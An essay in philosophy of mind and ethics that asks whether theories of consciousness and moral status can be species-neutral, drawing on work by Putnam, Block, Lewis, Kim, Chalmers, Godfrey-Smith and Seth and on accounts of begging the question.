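# Species-neutral theories of consciousness and ethics, and whether making humans fundamental begs the question

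## What it means to make humans fundamental, and when that begs the question

Philosophers who ask what makes a being conscious, or what makes it matter morally, usually want an answer that covers every possible being, including humans, bats, octopuses, machines, and any life on other planets. Such a theory is species-neutral, meaning that its basic principles name no species and apply to any being with the properties they mention. Critics reply that humans are hard to leave out, because we learn words such as "pain" from human cases, most of our evidence about experience comes from humans, and the values we argue about are ours. A theory is human-centred if it gives humans a role of this sort that no revision could remove. Opponents of human-centred theories often object that making humans fundamental begs the question, because the special place of humans is what is in dispute. Whether this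 objection is fair depends on which role the theory gives humans and on what counts as begging the question.

Suppose visitors arrive from another planet. Their bodies have a different chemistry from ours and contain no nerve cells. They build ships, learn our languages, keep agreements and look after their injured. When one of them burns a limb, it pulls the limb back and later tells us that the burn hurt. Are the visitors conscious, and do they matter morally?

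"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious, not merely awake. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, or, as it is often put, if there is something it is like to be that being. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, explains the notion with examples such as the sting of a pinch on the back of your hand, a tune hummed silently, and the memory of being thirsty or dizzy. These states share a property that is missing from the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on your retina. Researchers have not agreed on a definition by measurements, by components or by causes and effects, but Schwitzgebel thinks that shared examples are enough to explain the notion without one. The question about the visitors is therefore whether the burn felt like anything to them. Conceivably they react to it, report it and learn from it without experiencing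 anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if and only if it matters morally for its own sake. Denting your neighbour's car wrongs your neighbour, but there may also be a reason not to hurt her dog for the dog's own sake. Utilitarians take this to mean that we must count the being's interests when working out which action has the best results. Other philosophers think of moral status as a set of reasons that come before any such calculation, and some of them think it comes in degrees. The highest degree, full moral status, brings a very strong presumption against killing the being or experimenting on it, even to save several others. If the visitors have full moral status, we may not dissect one of them to cure five people. Moral status is a separate matter from consciousness, since some philosophers ask whether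 trees or whole ecosystems have moral status too.

A species-neutral theory can still be restrictive. "Only beings with nerve cells are conscious" mentions no species, yet it excludes the visitors. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, would more readily count them as conscious. Both principles are worded neutrally, but the reasons for choosing them may not be neutral. A theorist who picked nerve cells only because humans have them has still given humans a special role in the theory.

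### Four roles

Calling humans "fundamental" to mind or ethics can mean at least four things. Humans are the ground if a thing is conscious or valuable because it is human or stands in some relation to humans. They fix reference if human examples determine what our words refer to. They are the evidence if we learn about minds or values by studying humans. And they are the standpoint if whoever judges these matters does so with human faculties and concerns.

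| Role of humans | Example for mind | Example for ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The visitors feel nothing, because only a human organism can have experiences. | Killing this patient is wrong because the patient is human. |
| Fixer of reference | "Pain" means whatever state people are in when they burn a hand and it hurts. | "Good" means whatever humans would value after careful reflection. |
| Evidence | We know that anaesthetics stop pain because human patients tell us so. | We learn how bad betrayal is from what it does to people's lives. |
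| Standpoint | We can imagine the visitors' experiences only by starting from our own. | When we decide how to treat the visitors, we decide with human loyalties. |

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. With metals, for example, Earth fixed the reference of the word, because people taught it by pointing at local lumps of copper and gold. Earth also supplied the evidence, because they tested local samples, and it was the standpoint, because they did all this as inhabitants of one planet. But Earth was never the ground, because what makes something a metal is how its atoms hold together. The iron in a meteorite was metal long before it landed here.

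Schwitzgebel treats consciousness the same way. He introduces the word using only human examples, but insists that an essential feature of consciousness would have to be present in every possible conscious system, "whether human, animal, alien, or AI". The human examples establish what the word refers to without settling what makes something conscious.

Some words, unlike "metal", describe a thing's relation to something else. A plant is native to Britain because of its relation to Britain, not because of anything in its cells. A critic of species-neutral theories may think that "conscious", or more plausibly "good", is closer to "native" than to "metal". That view is intelligible, but it needs an argument. It isn't enough that the first samples were human, since the first samples of metal were terrestrial and being a metal doesn't depend on a relation to Earth.

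Someone could hold that being human is what gives us moral status and still deny that one has to be human to recognize it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reasons that go with moral status as impartial, applying to every moral agent, including an "intelligent Martian". If being human gave us moral status, Martians would have to respect us for it whatever their own concerns. Conversely, a person can judge from a human standpoint, as the philosopher Bernard Williams thought we must in ethics, and conclude that Martians matter for their own sake.

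### What begging the question is

In its philosophical sense, "begging the question" evokes a debater who asks an opponent to grant the very thing the debater is supposed to prove. The phrase comes from the Latin *petitio principii*, which translates Aristotle's Greek. This sense is older than the everyday one, in which "that begs the question" often means only "that raises the question".

In the plainest cases, the premise repeats the conclusion in other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately's example of arguing that unbounded freedom of speech must be good for the state because it is highly conducive to the community's interest that everyone enjoy perfect liberty of expressing his sentiments. Someone who argued that the visitors have no experiences because there is nothing it is like to be one of them would also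 be repeating the conclusion as a premise.

A question-begging argument can be logically valid, but it gives no support for its conclusion. Defining the fault as having the conclusion among the premises is too narrow. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, points out that anyone caught arguing "p, therefore p" can switch to "p or q; p or not-q; therefore p". Neither premise is now identical with p, but the argument is no better. A looser definition, on which an argument begs the question whenever its premises could not be true without its conclusion, would fit every valid argument, because it is the definition of validity. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm once remarked of such a charge that he seemed to be accused of "affirming the antecedent", which is the valid step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".

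Frank Jackson, in his book *Conditionals* (1987), explained the lack by asking what people use arguments for. Davies (2008), in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, sets out the account. Sometimes the purpose is to tease out what a hearer is already committed to. She believes the premises, and the argument makes her notice where they lead. At other times the purpose is to convince, and then the speaker offers the premises together with his evidence for them, which the hearer may borrow. Borrowed evidence can lose its force on the way. Evidence E supports a premise P, relative to background beliefs B, when

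Pr(P | E and B) > Pr(P | B),

and the speaker's B may not be the hearer's. On Jackson's account an argument begs the question when anyone sane who doubted the conclusion would have background beliefs relative to which "the evidence for the premises would be no evidence".

Suppose a speaker argues that the visitors are not conscious because their cries after a burn are empty reflexes, and offers as evidence that their bodies contain no nerve cells. The speaker already believes that nothing without nerve cells can feel, so for him the evidence raises the probability that the cries are empty from, say, 0.5 to nearly 1. A hearer who sees no connection between nerve cells and feeling accepts the evidence, but she gave the premise that the cries are empty a probability of 0.3 before she learned about the visitors' anatomy, and she still gives it 0.3 afterwards. The speaker can repair the argument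 if he has separate grounds for thinking that feeling requires nerve cells.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's account focuses on the arguer rather than the audience. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola 2009) reports his view that an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reason for believing it. Sinnott-Armstrong also distinguished an argument, which is a set of propositions including a conclusion, from the uses people make of it. For example, someone who has checked the municipal registers can give a good reason by saying "Jones is a man who has never married; therefore Jones is a bachelor". Someone else argues in a circle by offering the same words as a proof if he decided from Jones's appearance that Jones was a bachelor, inferred that Jones had never married, and then forgot where that belief came from.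 Ritola wants to keep an objective account alongside this one, because some premises seem unfit to support some conclusions no matter who is reasoning or how.

The two accounts can give different verdicts. *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question* (Mckeon, 2015) discusses an example from David Sanford. You argue that all the members of a club attended the University of Texas, that Twardowski is a member, and that he therefore attended the University of Texas. You believe the general premise only because you have asked every member, including Twardowski. Sanford holds that your argument begs the question. Another philosopher, John Biro, holds that it doesn't, because the club has a bylaw, unknown to you, that admits only people who attended the university, so the premise could be known without asking Twardowski. The same problem can arise with the premise "only humans are conscious".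 If someone believes it because she considered each candidate and ruled out the visitors along with the rest, her premise already depends on the conclusion that the visitors aren't conscious. She needs something like the bylaw, a law that ties experience to something only humans have, and she needs to know that law herself if she wants to convince anybody.

Fischer and Pendergraft (2013), in *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?*, give the most usable of these analyses while defending an argument about free will against the charge of begging the question. They hold that an argument begs the question exactly when the person who gives it would have no grounds for the crucial premise if we set aside his belief in the conclusion. Those independent grounds need only make the premise plausible. They reject the view that a premise begs the question if nobody would accept it without first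 accepting the conclusion, because what people would accept is a fact about their psychology rather than their reasons. They also distinguish begging the question in general from begging it against a particular audience. Sanford (1972), in *Begging the Question*, observed that we usually understand the charge in the second way. The disputes about humans are mostly of this second kind, so from here on, to beg the question is to rest an argument on a premise that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept.

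Whether an argument begs the question depends on how strong the independent reason for its premise must be. G. E. Moore, for example, held up his hands and concluded that there is an external world. Fischer and Pendergraft think that Moore did not beg the question, because he could see and feel his hands. For readers who disagree, they offer a stricter standard, under which the reason must be contrastive, meaning that it supports the premise and also counts against the rival possibility that worries the doubter. Moore's reason fails this standard, since a brain in a vat would have the same sensations. The choice of standard matters for the visitors. The fact that every human who reports pain has nerve cells fits the claim that pain requires nerve cells, but it fits equally well the claim that nerve cells are one of several ways to produce pain. It may be some reason to believe the first claim,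 but it is hardly a contrastive one.

With this in hand, compare three ways of arguing that the visitors have no experiences.

- "They have no experiences, since there is nothing it is like to be them." The premise restates the conclusion.
- "They have no experiences, since real experience is human experience." This says something more general, but a doubter who asks why she should believe it will hear only that the visitors do not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a parallel: an opponent of capital punishment calls it "murder", and so treats as settled whether it is a wrongful killing.
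- "They have no experiences, since experience requires nerve cells." Plenty of philosophers reject this. Its defenders can still point to what anaesthetics and injuries to the nervous system do to people's experience, and a doubter can weigh that. The premise is disputed and nothing worse.

People often confuse the last of these with the others. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one of its premises. If a disputed premise were enough to beg the question, every valid argument would beg the question against anyone who rejects its conclusion.

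Arbitrariness and narrow sampling are also often called begging the question, but they are different faults. A principle is arbitrary if it treats two cases differently and no relevant difference between them explains why. A rule that gave moral status only to beings born on weekdays would be arbitrary even if nobody ever argued for it, whereas only an argument can beg the question. A sample is narrow if it covers too few kinds of cases. Someone who has handled only copper and gold has some evidence that all metals are reddish or yellow, but too little, and seeing a piece of silver would show him that he was wrong. The human evidence about consciousness could be narrow in this way without anyone having begged the question, and adding more human cases would not fix an argument that does beg it.

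### The objection in two parts, and the countercharge

The objection to human-centred theories of mind then runs as follows.

1. At the outset it is open whether the visitors are conscious.
2. The human-centred theorist reaches a verdict of "no" from the premise that consciousness depends on humans in a way that leaves the visitors out.
3. Someone who doubts the verdict has no reason to accept that premise, apart from the verdict itself.
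4. So the human-centred theorist begs the question.

The version for ethics has the same shape.

1. At the outset it is open whether the visitors matter morally for their own sake.
2. The human-centred theorist reaches a verdict of "no" from the premise that only being human, or being valued by humans, gives a being any moral importance.
3. Someone who doubts the verdict has no reason to accept that premise, apart from the verdict itself.
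4. So the human-centred theorist begs the question.

Given the definition above, the reasoning in both is valid, so their success depends almost entirely on the claim that the doubter has no independent reason to accept the premise about humans. That claim seems most plausible where humans are the ground. Where humans only fix reference, the premise is about how words work, and a doubter can check it against how speakers use those words in odd cases. Where humans are the evidence, both sides can accept the evidence, and the worry is that the sample is narrow. The claim that we judge as humans is close to a truism, so the doubter can readily grant it, but no verdict on the visitors follows without a further premise, which is then the one to examine.

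The ethical version raises a difficulty that the version for mind raises less sharply, if at all. Someone may offer "because they are human" as a moral reason that rests on no deeper one. Every moral theory has some reason like this, and supporting it is hard, though not impossible. The free-will argument that Fischer and Pendergraft defend rests on a principle of this sort, that we are free only to add to the past as it already is. They support the principle by showing what may follow from denying it. In their example, Sam saw a boy badly hurt on an icy pavement on Monday. Sam's character is such that, if he were to decide on Tuesday to go skating, the accident would not have happened. Without the principle, it can seem that Sam ought to go skating for the boy's sake, which is absurd whatever one already thinks about free will and determinism. Cases like this could also support a moral principle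 about humans, or one about suffering.

The species-neutral theorist can also be accused of begging the question. She has taken "human" out of her principles, but she still had to choose which properties to put in, and her critics never agreed to those either. Schwitzgebel lists ten features that a reasonable theorist might regard as essential to consciousness, including some awareness of one's own experiences, the unity of experiences had at the same time, and the availability of experience to memory, planning and speech. He argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can tell us which of the ten, if any, are essential. So a theorist who concludes that the visitors are conscious because they plan and report has assumed that planning and reporting are enough, while one who denies it because their minds are disunified has assumed that unity is necessary. Both assumptions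 still need support, even though neither mentions humans.

A similar problem arises in ethics. Most people believe that infants and adults with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and that most animals do not. A theorist who bases full status on sophisticated reasoning excludes infants. If she lowers the requirement enough to include them, she also includes many animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey concludes that no existing account of the grounds of moral status fully solves this problem. Some philosophers have responded by giving up the common belief. They may be right to do so, but a critic can still ask them to defend that choice.

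The countercharge does not clear the human-centred theorist of begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the fallacy of answering a criticism with "you too" using the example of a neighbour who tells you to exercise but never exercises himself. His advice may still be good. If both theorists rest on premises that their opponents have no reason to accept, then both have begged the question and nobody has learned anything about the visitors. For both "only humans" and "anything that suffers", it is more useful to ask what reason someone who doubted the conclusion could have to accept the premise.

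### The substitution test

A simple and useful check, which we can call the substitution test, is to replace humans with another species in an argument that a human gives about humans. We then ask whether that species could give the argument with equal right, and what follows if it could. The test doesn't involve estimating how typical humans are, unlike the Copernican principle, the idea that we should not assume our own position is special.

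Suppose a human reasons: "I know from my own case that a body like mine has experiences. The visitors' bodies are very unlike mine. So the visitors probably have none." A visitor can make the same argument and conclude that humans probably have no experiences, which the human knows is false. The visitor's first premise may be untrue, since a being without experiences knows nothing from its own case, but the human cannot learn from her own argument whether it is. If the visitors are conscious, they have reasoned exactly as she did, from equally good premises, and reached a false conclusion about her. She therefore has no more reason to trust the argument about them than they have to trust it about her.

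The test can show that two symmetrical arguments give no reason to prefer one conclusion to the other, but it cannot show that either conclusion is false. If two people hold tickets in the same lottery, and each says, "I have a strong feeling about this ticket, so it will win," their arguments are equally weak, yet one of them may be holding the winning ticket. Similarly, the visitors may really have no experiences. Some arguments also do not survive the swap. If humans have compared thousands of patients under anaesthetic and the visitors have never run such a study, the visitors cannot match an argument based on it, and that argument deserves an answer on its merits.

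Sometimes the swap succeeds and no conflict results. Every parent can argue, "She is my daughter, so I should save her first," and all of them can be right, because each conclusion is about what that parent should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such reasons from moral status. A parent has a special reason not to kill his own child, but a stranger's child has the same moral status. Humans and visitors could likewise each owe their own kind something extra without contradicting each other. But they would contradict each other if each claimed the higher moral status for their own kind, because the reasons that come with moral status apply to every agent. If "they are our own kind" were enough to give humans the higher status, it would also be enough to give it to the visitors, and anyone choosing between a human and a visitor would have to rank each above the other.

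## Theories of mind that are meant to cover every possible mind

U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued in the 1950s that a sensation is a process in the brain, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. Philosophers soon took the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as their stock example of what pain might be. If this identity theory is right and pain is the firing of C-fibres, then beings with no nerve cells, such as the visitor who burned a limb, cannot feel pain, whatever they tell us.

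Behaviourism, the identity theory's predecessor, could apply to creatures of any build, because it identified a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. But it left out what goes on inside the animal. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam described two animals whose motor nerves have been cut. Neither can behave in any way, so their dispositions are the same. But if one has also lost its pain fibres, only the other feels pain. The identity theory took account of such internal differences but seemed to cover only animals built like us.

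### From brain states to functional states

Putnam read the identity theory as a claim about every organism, and asked what the world would have to be like for that claim to be true.

1. If pain is a certain physical and chemical state of the brain, then any organism is in pain exactly when its brain is in that state.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses feel pain, and extraterrestrials may feel it too.
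3. So the state must be possible in all of their brains and impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain. A law of nature must also guarantee its presence in any extraterrestrial that does feel pain.
4. There is probably no such state.
5. So pain is probably not a brain state.

Putnam conceded that the fourth step could be false. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, into nearly the same structure, so perhaps evolution also produces the same pain state everywhere. But identity theorists hold that every mental state is a brain state, so a single state that mammals and octopuses share, such as hunger, would refute their theory if its chemistry differed in the two animals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that we could find such a state. Philosophers now call the idea that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems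 "multiple realizability".

An identity theorist might answer that octopuses feel no pain because they lack the right brain state. Putnam's independent argument was that we judge whether an animal is hungry or in pain from its behaviour, and that similar behaviour in two animals is a much better reason to suspect that their inner workings are similarly organized than that their physical details match. But this argument works better for hunger and thirst than for pain. We would hardly call an animal thirsty unless it tended to look for drink, whereas someone can grant that an octopus does everything an injured animal does and still wonder whether it hurts.

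Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and the view that mental states in general are functional states became known as functionalism. He borrowed the machine table from the theory of computing. For each state and input, the table gives the probabilities of the possible outputs and next states. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block illustrates such tables with a drinks machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime gets you a Coke, and a nickel gets you nothing but moves the machine into its second state. In the second state, a nickel gets you a Coke, a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Being in the second state consists entirely in responding to coins in this way, whether the machine works by gears, circuits or a clerk behind a panel.

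The table for a creature that feels pain would be far more complicated. Putnam suggested that the creature must have something like preferences, learn from experience, and have sense organs that normally signal damage to its body. Pain is then the state of receiving from these organs signals that the creature ranks as very bad. None of these conditions requires neurons, and Putnam even allowed that a body together with a soul could have the right organization. In *The Mind-Body Problem*, published in *Scientific American*, Fodor (1981) wrote that functionalism left open the possibility that calculating machines could feel pain and disembodied spirits could think.

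Other functionalists start from a theory of how mental states cause one another and replace each mental word with a variable. Block gives a toy example, in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The definition of pain then reads:

x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both F₂ and a cry of "ouch", F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and x is in F₁.

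The definition isn't circular, because it no longer uses the words "pain" and "worry". But it is far too easy to satisfy, since a device with artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape recorder would count as being in pain. Functionalists bet that no painless device of this kind could satisfy a rich enough theory.

If a mind is a kind of organization, we can ask what kinds are possible. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, proposed a research programme on this question in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984). He wanted researchers to survey the capacities of people, infants, other animals and machines, and to work out which mechanisms could produce which combinations, rather than look for a single line between things with minds and things without. He expected the space of possible minds to contain many small discontinuities and no single great divide. On his account,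 humans occupy a few regions of this space and have no special place in it.

### Too many minds or too few

Block doubted that any version of functionalism could correctly separate things that have minds from things that don't. He called a theory chauvinist if it denies minds to beings that have them, and liberal if it grants minds to things that lack them. Functionalists had faulted the identity theory for chauvinism and behaviourism for liberalism, but Block argued that their own theory must have one fault or the other.

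To support the charge that functionalism is too liberal, Block asks us to imagine a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs switch on lamps, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man has a single task. One of them, for instance, waits until the card shows G and lamp 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the men carry out the machine table that describes you. In a second version, a billion people with two-way radios do the same work for an hour. A functionalist who identifies your mental states with states in this table must say that the whole system has them too, including your headache. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be such a system.

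The objection that the billion people would be too slow is weak, because we could meet intelligent beings who seem almost motionless to us except in time-lapse films, and who can make sense of us only in slow motion.

Block admits that intuitions of this sort are unreliable, and that a lump of grey tissue having experiences is no more plausible than a crowd of little men having them. But we know that we have brains and experiences, so we know that a system with a brain can have experiences, whereas we have no such knowledge about crowds. Engineers also built the homunculus-headed system to copy us, so we can explain why it winces without assuming that it feels pain.

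The first half of this reply does less well under the substitution test. If the homunculus-headed system has experiences, it knows that a crowd can have them, and it can wonder whether brains can. Block discusses a similar worry, in which X-rays reveal trained fleas in his own head. He answers that the supposition begs the question against him. He does have experiences, so supposing that he is flea-headed assumes that a flea-headed being has them, which is what he doubts. His answer is fair, but the swap still shows that his evidence only gives us a reason to be sure about brains and unsure about crowds, not a reason to be sure that crowds feel nothing. The point about copying still holds after the swap, because nobody designed us to imitate a crowd.

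A functionalist can exclude the crowd by requiring more than outward similarity. On a stricter theory, a being has mental states only if the detailed psychology that scientists discover in humans is also true of it. Against this theory, Block imagines Martians with whom we trade, exchange novels and argue about philosophy. Psychologists then find that Martian minds work differently from ours. For example, Martians rely more on memory and less on computation than we do, and they reason from more axioms and fewer rules. The stricter theory implies that these Martians have no beliefs and enjoy nothing, which Block calls crude human chauvinism. The theory is also not worded neutrally, since it mentions human psychology.

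To replace human psychology with a universal psychology that also covers Martians, we would first have to decide which beings it should cover, which was the original question. Block allows that we might start with an intuitive list and improve it as we go, as other sciences have done. He expects the result to depend somewhat on which organisms we happen to discover first.

Functionalists also have trouble describing inputs and outputs in a way that fits every possible mind. They often refer to light reaching the eyes and movements of arms and legs, but snakes have no arms, and some creature elsewhere might communicate by magnetic fields. If they require only inputs and outputs of some sort, their theory counts far too many things as minds. A rich eccentric could manipulate the finances of Bolivia until credits, debits and growth rates had the same pattern of causes and effects as his own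 mind, and Block treats it as given that the Bolivian economy has no mental states. A separate description for each species would miss creatures that could exist but never do, and it would not tell us what all beings in pain have in common.

According to Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work, his later view is that the billion-person system would be intelligent and have beliefs and desires, but should be regarded as having no experiences. If that is right, functionalism could be a good species-neutral theory of intelligence but the wrong theory of consciousness.

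### The madman and the Martian

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), David Lewis wanted a theory of mind that allowed for two beings he thought were possible and in pain. The first is a madman, a human whose pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to be rid of it. The second is a Martian who behaves as we do when pinched but has a hydraulic mind, and the pinch inflates small cavities in his feet. A functionalist has trouble explaining the madman's pain because it lacks the usual causes and effects of pain, while an identity theorist has trouble explaining the Martian's because he has no C-fibres.

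Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out Lewis's solution, which has two parts.

- A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the typical causes and effects of pain whenever a member of the population is in it.
- An individual is in pain if he is in a state that is pain for the appropriate population.

On David Lewis's theory, "pain" works rather like "head of state", which picks out a president in one country and a monarch in another. C-fibre firing is pain for humans because it plays the causal role of pain in nearly all of them. A madman is in pain when his C-fibres fire, even though the firing plays a different role in him. A Martian is in pain when his foot cavities inflate, because that state plays the causal role of pain among Martians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes the theory as reconciling the motives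 behind functionalism and the identity theory. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis said that he did not know whether he was a functionalist.

But which population is the appropriate one? Lewis gave four criteria for choosing a population P for an individual X.

1. P is the human population.
2. X is a member of P.
3. X is not exceptional within P.
4. P is a natural kind, such as a species.

Lewis included the first criterion because the concept of pain, and the word, are ours. His theory therefore mentions humans by name, even though he designed it to cover Martians. The other three criteria together usually pick out the species of whoever is in pain.

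Alward took the four criteria to have equal weight and counted how many each population satisfies. For an ordinary Martian, the Martian population beats humanity by three to two, since humanity satisfies the first and fourth criteria whoever X is. For the human madman, humanity beats the population of human madmen by three to two. But Lewis also wanted to say that a mad Martian is in pain when his foot cavities inflate, and here three populations tie at two criteria each. Martians satisfy the second and fourth, humans the first and fourth, and mad Martians the second and third.

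Suppose a Martian philosopher writes the same paper but puts "P is the Martian population" first, arguing that the word in her language belongs to Martians. Alward's way of counting gives these results.

| X | Lewis's version | The Martian's version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Humans, 4 to 1 | Humans, 3 to 2 |
| Ordinary Martian | Martians, 3 to 2 | Martians, 4 to 1 |
| Human madman | Humans, 3 to 2 | Tie, 2 each |
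| Martian madman | Tie, 2 each | Martians, 3 to 2 |

The two philosophers agree about everyone ordinary but disagree about both madmen, and each can settle only the case of the madman from their own species. Nothing about the madmen explains this difference, so the first criterion is arbitrary in the sense explained earlier, at least if the criteria have equal weight. It would be harsh to say that Lewis begged the question with it, because he never used it to argue that some alien feels nothing. He based the criterion on how the word "pain" gets its meaning, and he let that help decide who is in pain.

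Perhaps both philosophers could be right, like two parents who each ought to save their own child. "Pain" and the Martian word might express slightly different concepts, so the philosophers would not be contradicting each other. But Lewis's own view makes this hard to accept. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) insisted that "to have pain and to feel pain are one and the same", so a theory of which states are pain is also a theory of how they feel. Whether there is a definite answer to how the mad Martian feels would then depend on whose language we ask in.

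Giving the first and third criteria less weight gets the mad Martian right, but Alward finds that each must then outrank the other in a different case. Suppose humans belong to a larger natural kind, and in most of its members C-fibres do what they do in the madman. Being human must then count for more than being unexceptional if humanity is to remain the madman's population. But robots are not a natural kind, so we can judge an intelligent robot by other robots instead of by humans only if being unexceptional counts for more than being human. We might do better to drop the first criterion and use the narrowest natural kind to which X belongs. That removes humans from the theory and treats the human madman and the mad Martian alike, but it still leaves the robot without a population.

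Even then, whether someone is in pain depends on how others of his kind are built. If nearly all humans had been wired like the madman, his C-fibre firing would not have been pain, although nothing inside him would have been different. Lewis also accepted this sort of dependence in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he wrote that we should not try to work out a man's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him alone, unless he is the only one of his kind. He denied that pain was possible for a being that is mad, alien and unique, whose state plays the causal role of pain in nobody. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from the absence of others of its kind.

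### A separate pain for each species

Jaegwon Kim agreed with Putnam that pain takes different physical forms in different creatures, but drew the opposite conclusion. In "Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction" (1992), he argued that scientists can still reduce mental states to physical ones, one species or type of bodily structure at a time. Human pain reduces to one physical state, octopus pain to another, and Martian pain, if there is any, to a third. Each reduction supports its own laws, so there would be separate human and Martian psychologies instead of a universal one.

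Kim compares pain in general to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. You could test a thousand pieces of jadeite and learn nothing about nephrite, so there are no interesting laws about jade as such. If the states that play the causal role of pain are as varied as Putnam believed, then pain isn't a single scientific kind either. "Pain" would still be a useful word, with a description that many different states satisfy.

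I can accept that two green stones have little in common besides their looks, but this is harder to accept about human and Martian pain, because they would seem to share the one thing we cared about, which is that they hurt. Block's complaint about lists of species applies here too. Kim can say what makes a human's state pain and what makes an octopus's state pain, but for Martians he can only tell us to check whether some state of theirs fits the description. That leaves open whether the state feels like anything. Kim later argued, in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), that the felt quality of experience resists this kind of reduction.

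### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that material does not matter imagines replacing the parts of a single human brain. Zenon Pylyshyn gave an early version in 1980, and Tom Cuda used little men as the replacement parts in "Against Neural Chauvinism" (1985). David Chalmers worked out the details in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.

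1. Take a conscious person and replace one of her neurons with an artificial part that responds to its neighbours, and affects them, exactly as the neuron did.
2. Carry on until no neurons remain. Since every part does what its predecessor did, she behaves as she would have done anyway, and says the same things about her experiences.
3. Suppose that she has no experiences at the end. Then they either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually.
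4. It is implausible that replacing one neuron among billions could take someone from vivid experience to none.
5. If they faded, then halfway through she had only dim experiences while sincerely reporting vivid ones. It is implausible that an attentive and rational person could be so wrong about her own experience.
6. So she still has her experiences at the end, and the organization of her brain is enough for them, whatever its material.

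This argument is meant to reach a species-neutral conclusion from human evidence. It starts with someone we already know to be conscious and changes only what she is made of. Even if it works, it shows only that an organization like ours is enough for experience. The visitors' organization may be quite different, so whether they have experience remains open.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Godfrey-Smith rejects the first step. He argues that no part made of a different material does exactly what a neuron does, because it will fire a millisecond early or late, or move a few more ions. Two systems can be functionally similar to various degrees, but a perfect duplicate makes no sense if every detail counts, and small differences will build up as the replacements go on. He credits this argument to Rosa Cao, whose "Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism"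 (2022) argues that the many jobs neurons do tightly limit what could replace them. Block makes a similar point, noting that neurons affect one another through chemicals that spread slowly in the surrounding fluid and through junctions that let molecules pass directly between cells. A small chip might not be able to reproduce all of this in time.

Chalmers replied that a neuron given the same input twice won't respond in exactly the same way, so an artificial part only has to stay within the neuron's normal range of variation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, so small differences compound over time. I would add, in Chalmers's favor, that a fever or a cup of coffee also changes the timing of our neurons, and we remain conscious. Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim otherwise. His objection removes an argument that biology is irrelevant, but he says himself that it doesn't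 show that biological details matter.

Block's second objection, which Godfrey-Smith more or less endorses, is that even if the replacement left the person's behaviour unchanged, inferring that her experience also stayed the same would beg the question, because the dispute is about whether experience can change without behaviour changing. This seems right if the inference rests on behaviour alone, but Chalmers's fifth step tries to supply a reason for it that a doubter can assess. In everyday life, attentive people rarely mistake a faint pain for a violent one. But all of this evidence comes from people with ordinary brains, and a doubter would expect to find it too. It may make the premise plausible, but it doesn't count against her rival view. Phillips (2022), reviewing *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, reports that Block also points to patients who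 are paralysed on one side and deny it, as a warning against assuming that beliefs about experience could never differ greatly from the experience itself.

### Only living things

Godfrey-Smith proposes that experience depends on both the network of connections between cells in a nervous system and its slower, large-scale electrical rhythms, which scalp electrodes can detect, working together. Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, so the researchers could tell which object a fly was attending to from the rate present in its brain. Flies normally prefer the larger object. When the researchers used light to activate a reward circuit and tied the reward to the smaller object, the flies attended to that object more often, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

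A fly has no cortex, so if these rhythms matter to experience, they matter in brains very unlike ours. But the experiment is evidence about attention, and someone could accept it and still doubt that flies feel anything. Godfrey-Smith concludes that an artificial system would need hardware quite different from today's computers to be a serious candidate for consciousness, but that it might not have to be alive.

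In "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism" (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The philosopher John Searle had earlier used the name "biological naturalism" for his own view that brains cause consciousness through their biology. Seth starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its inputs, and that its most basic predictions help keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. This regulation reaches down to single cells, which must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive. Seth therefore argues that what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of, in the way that a program can be separated from the computer that runs it.

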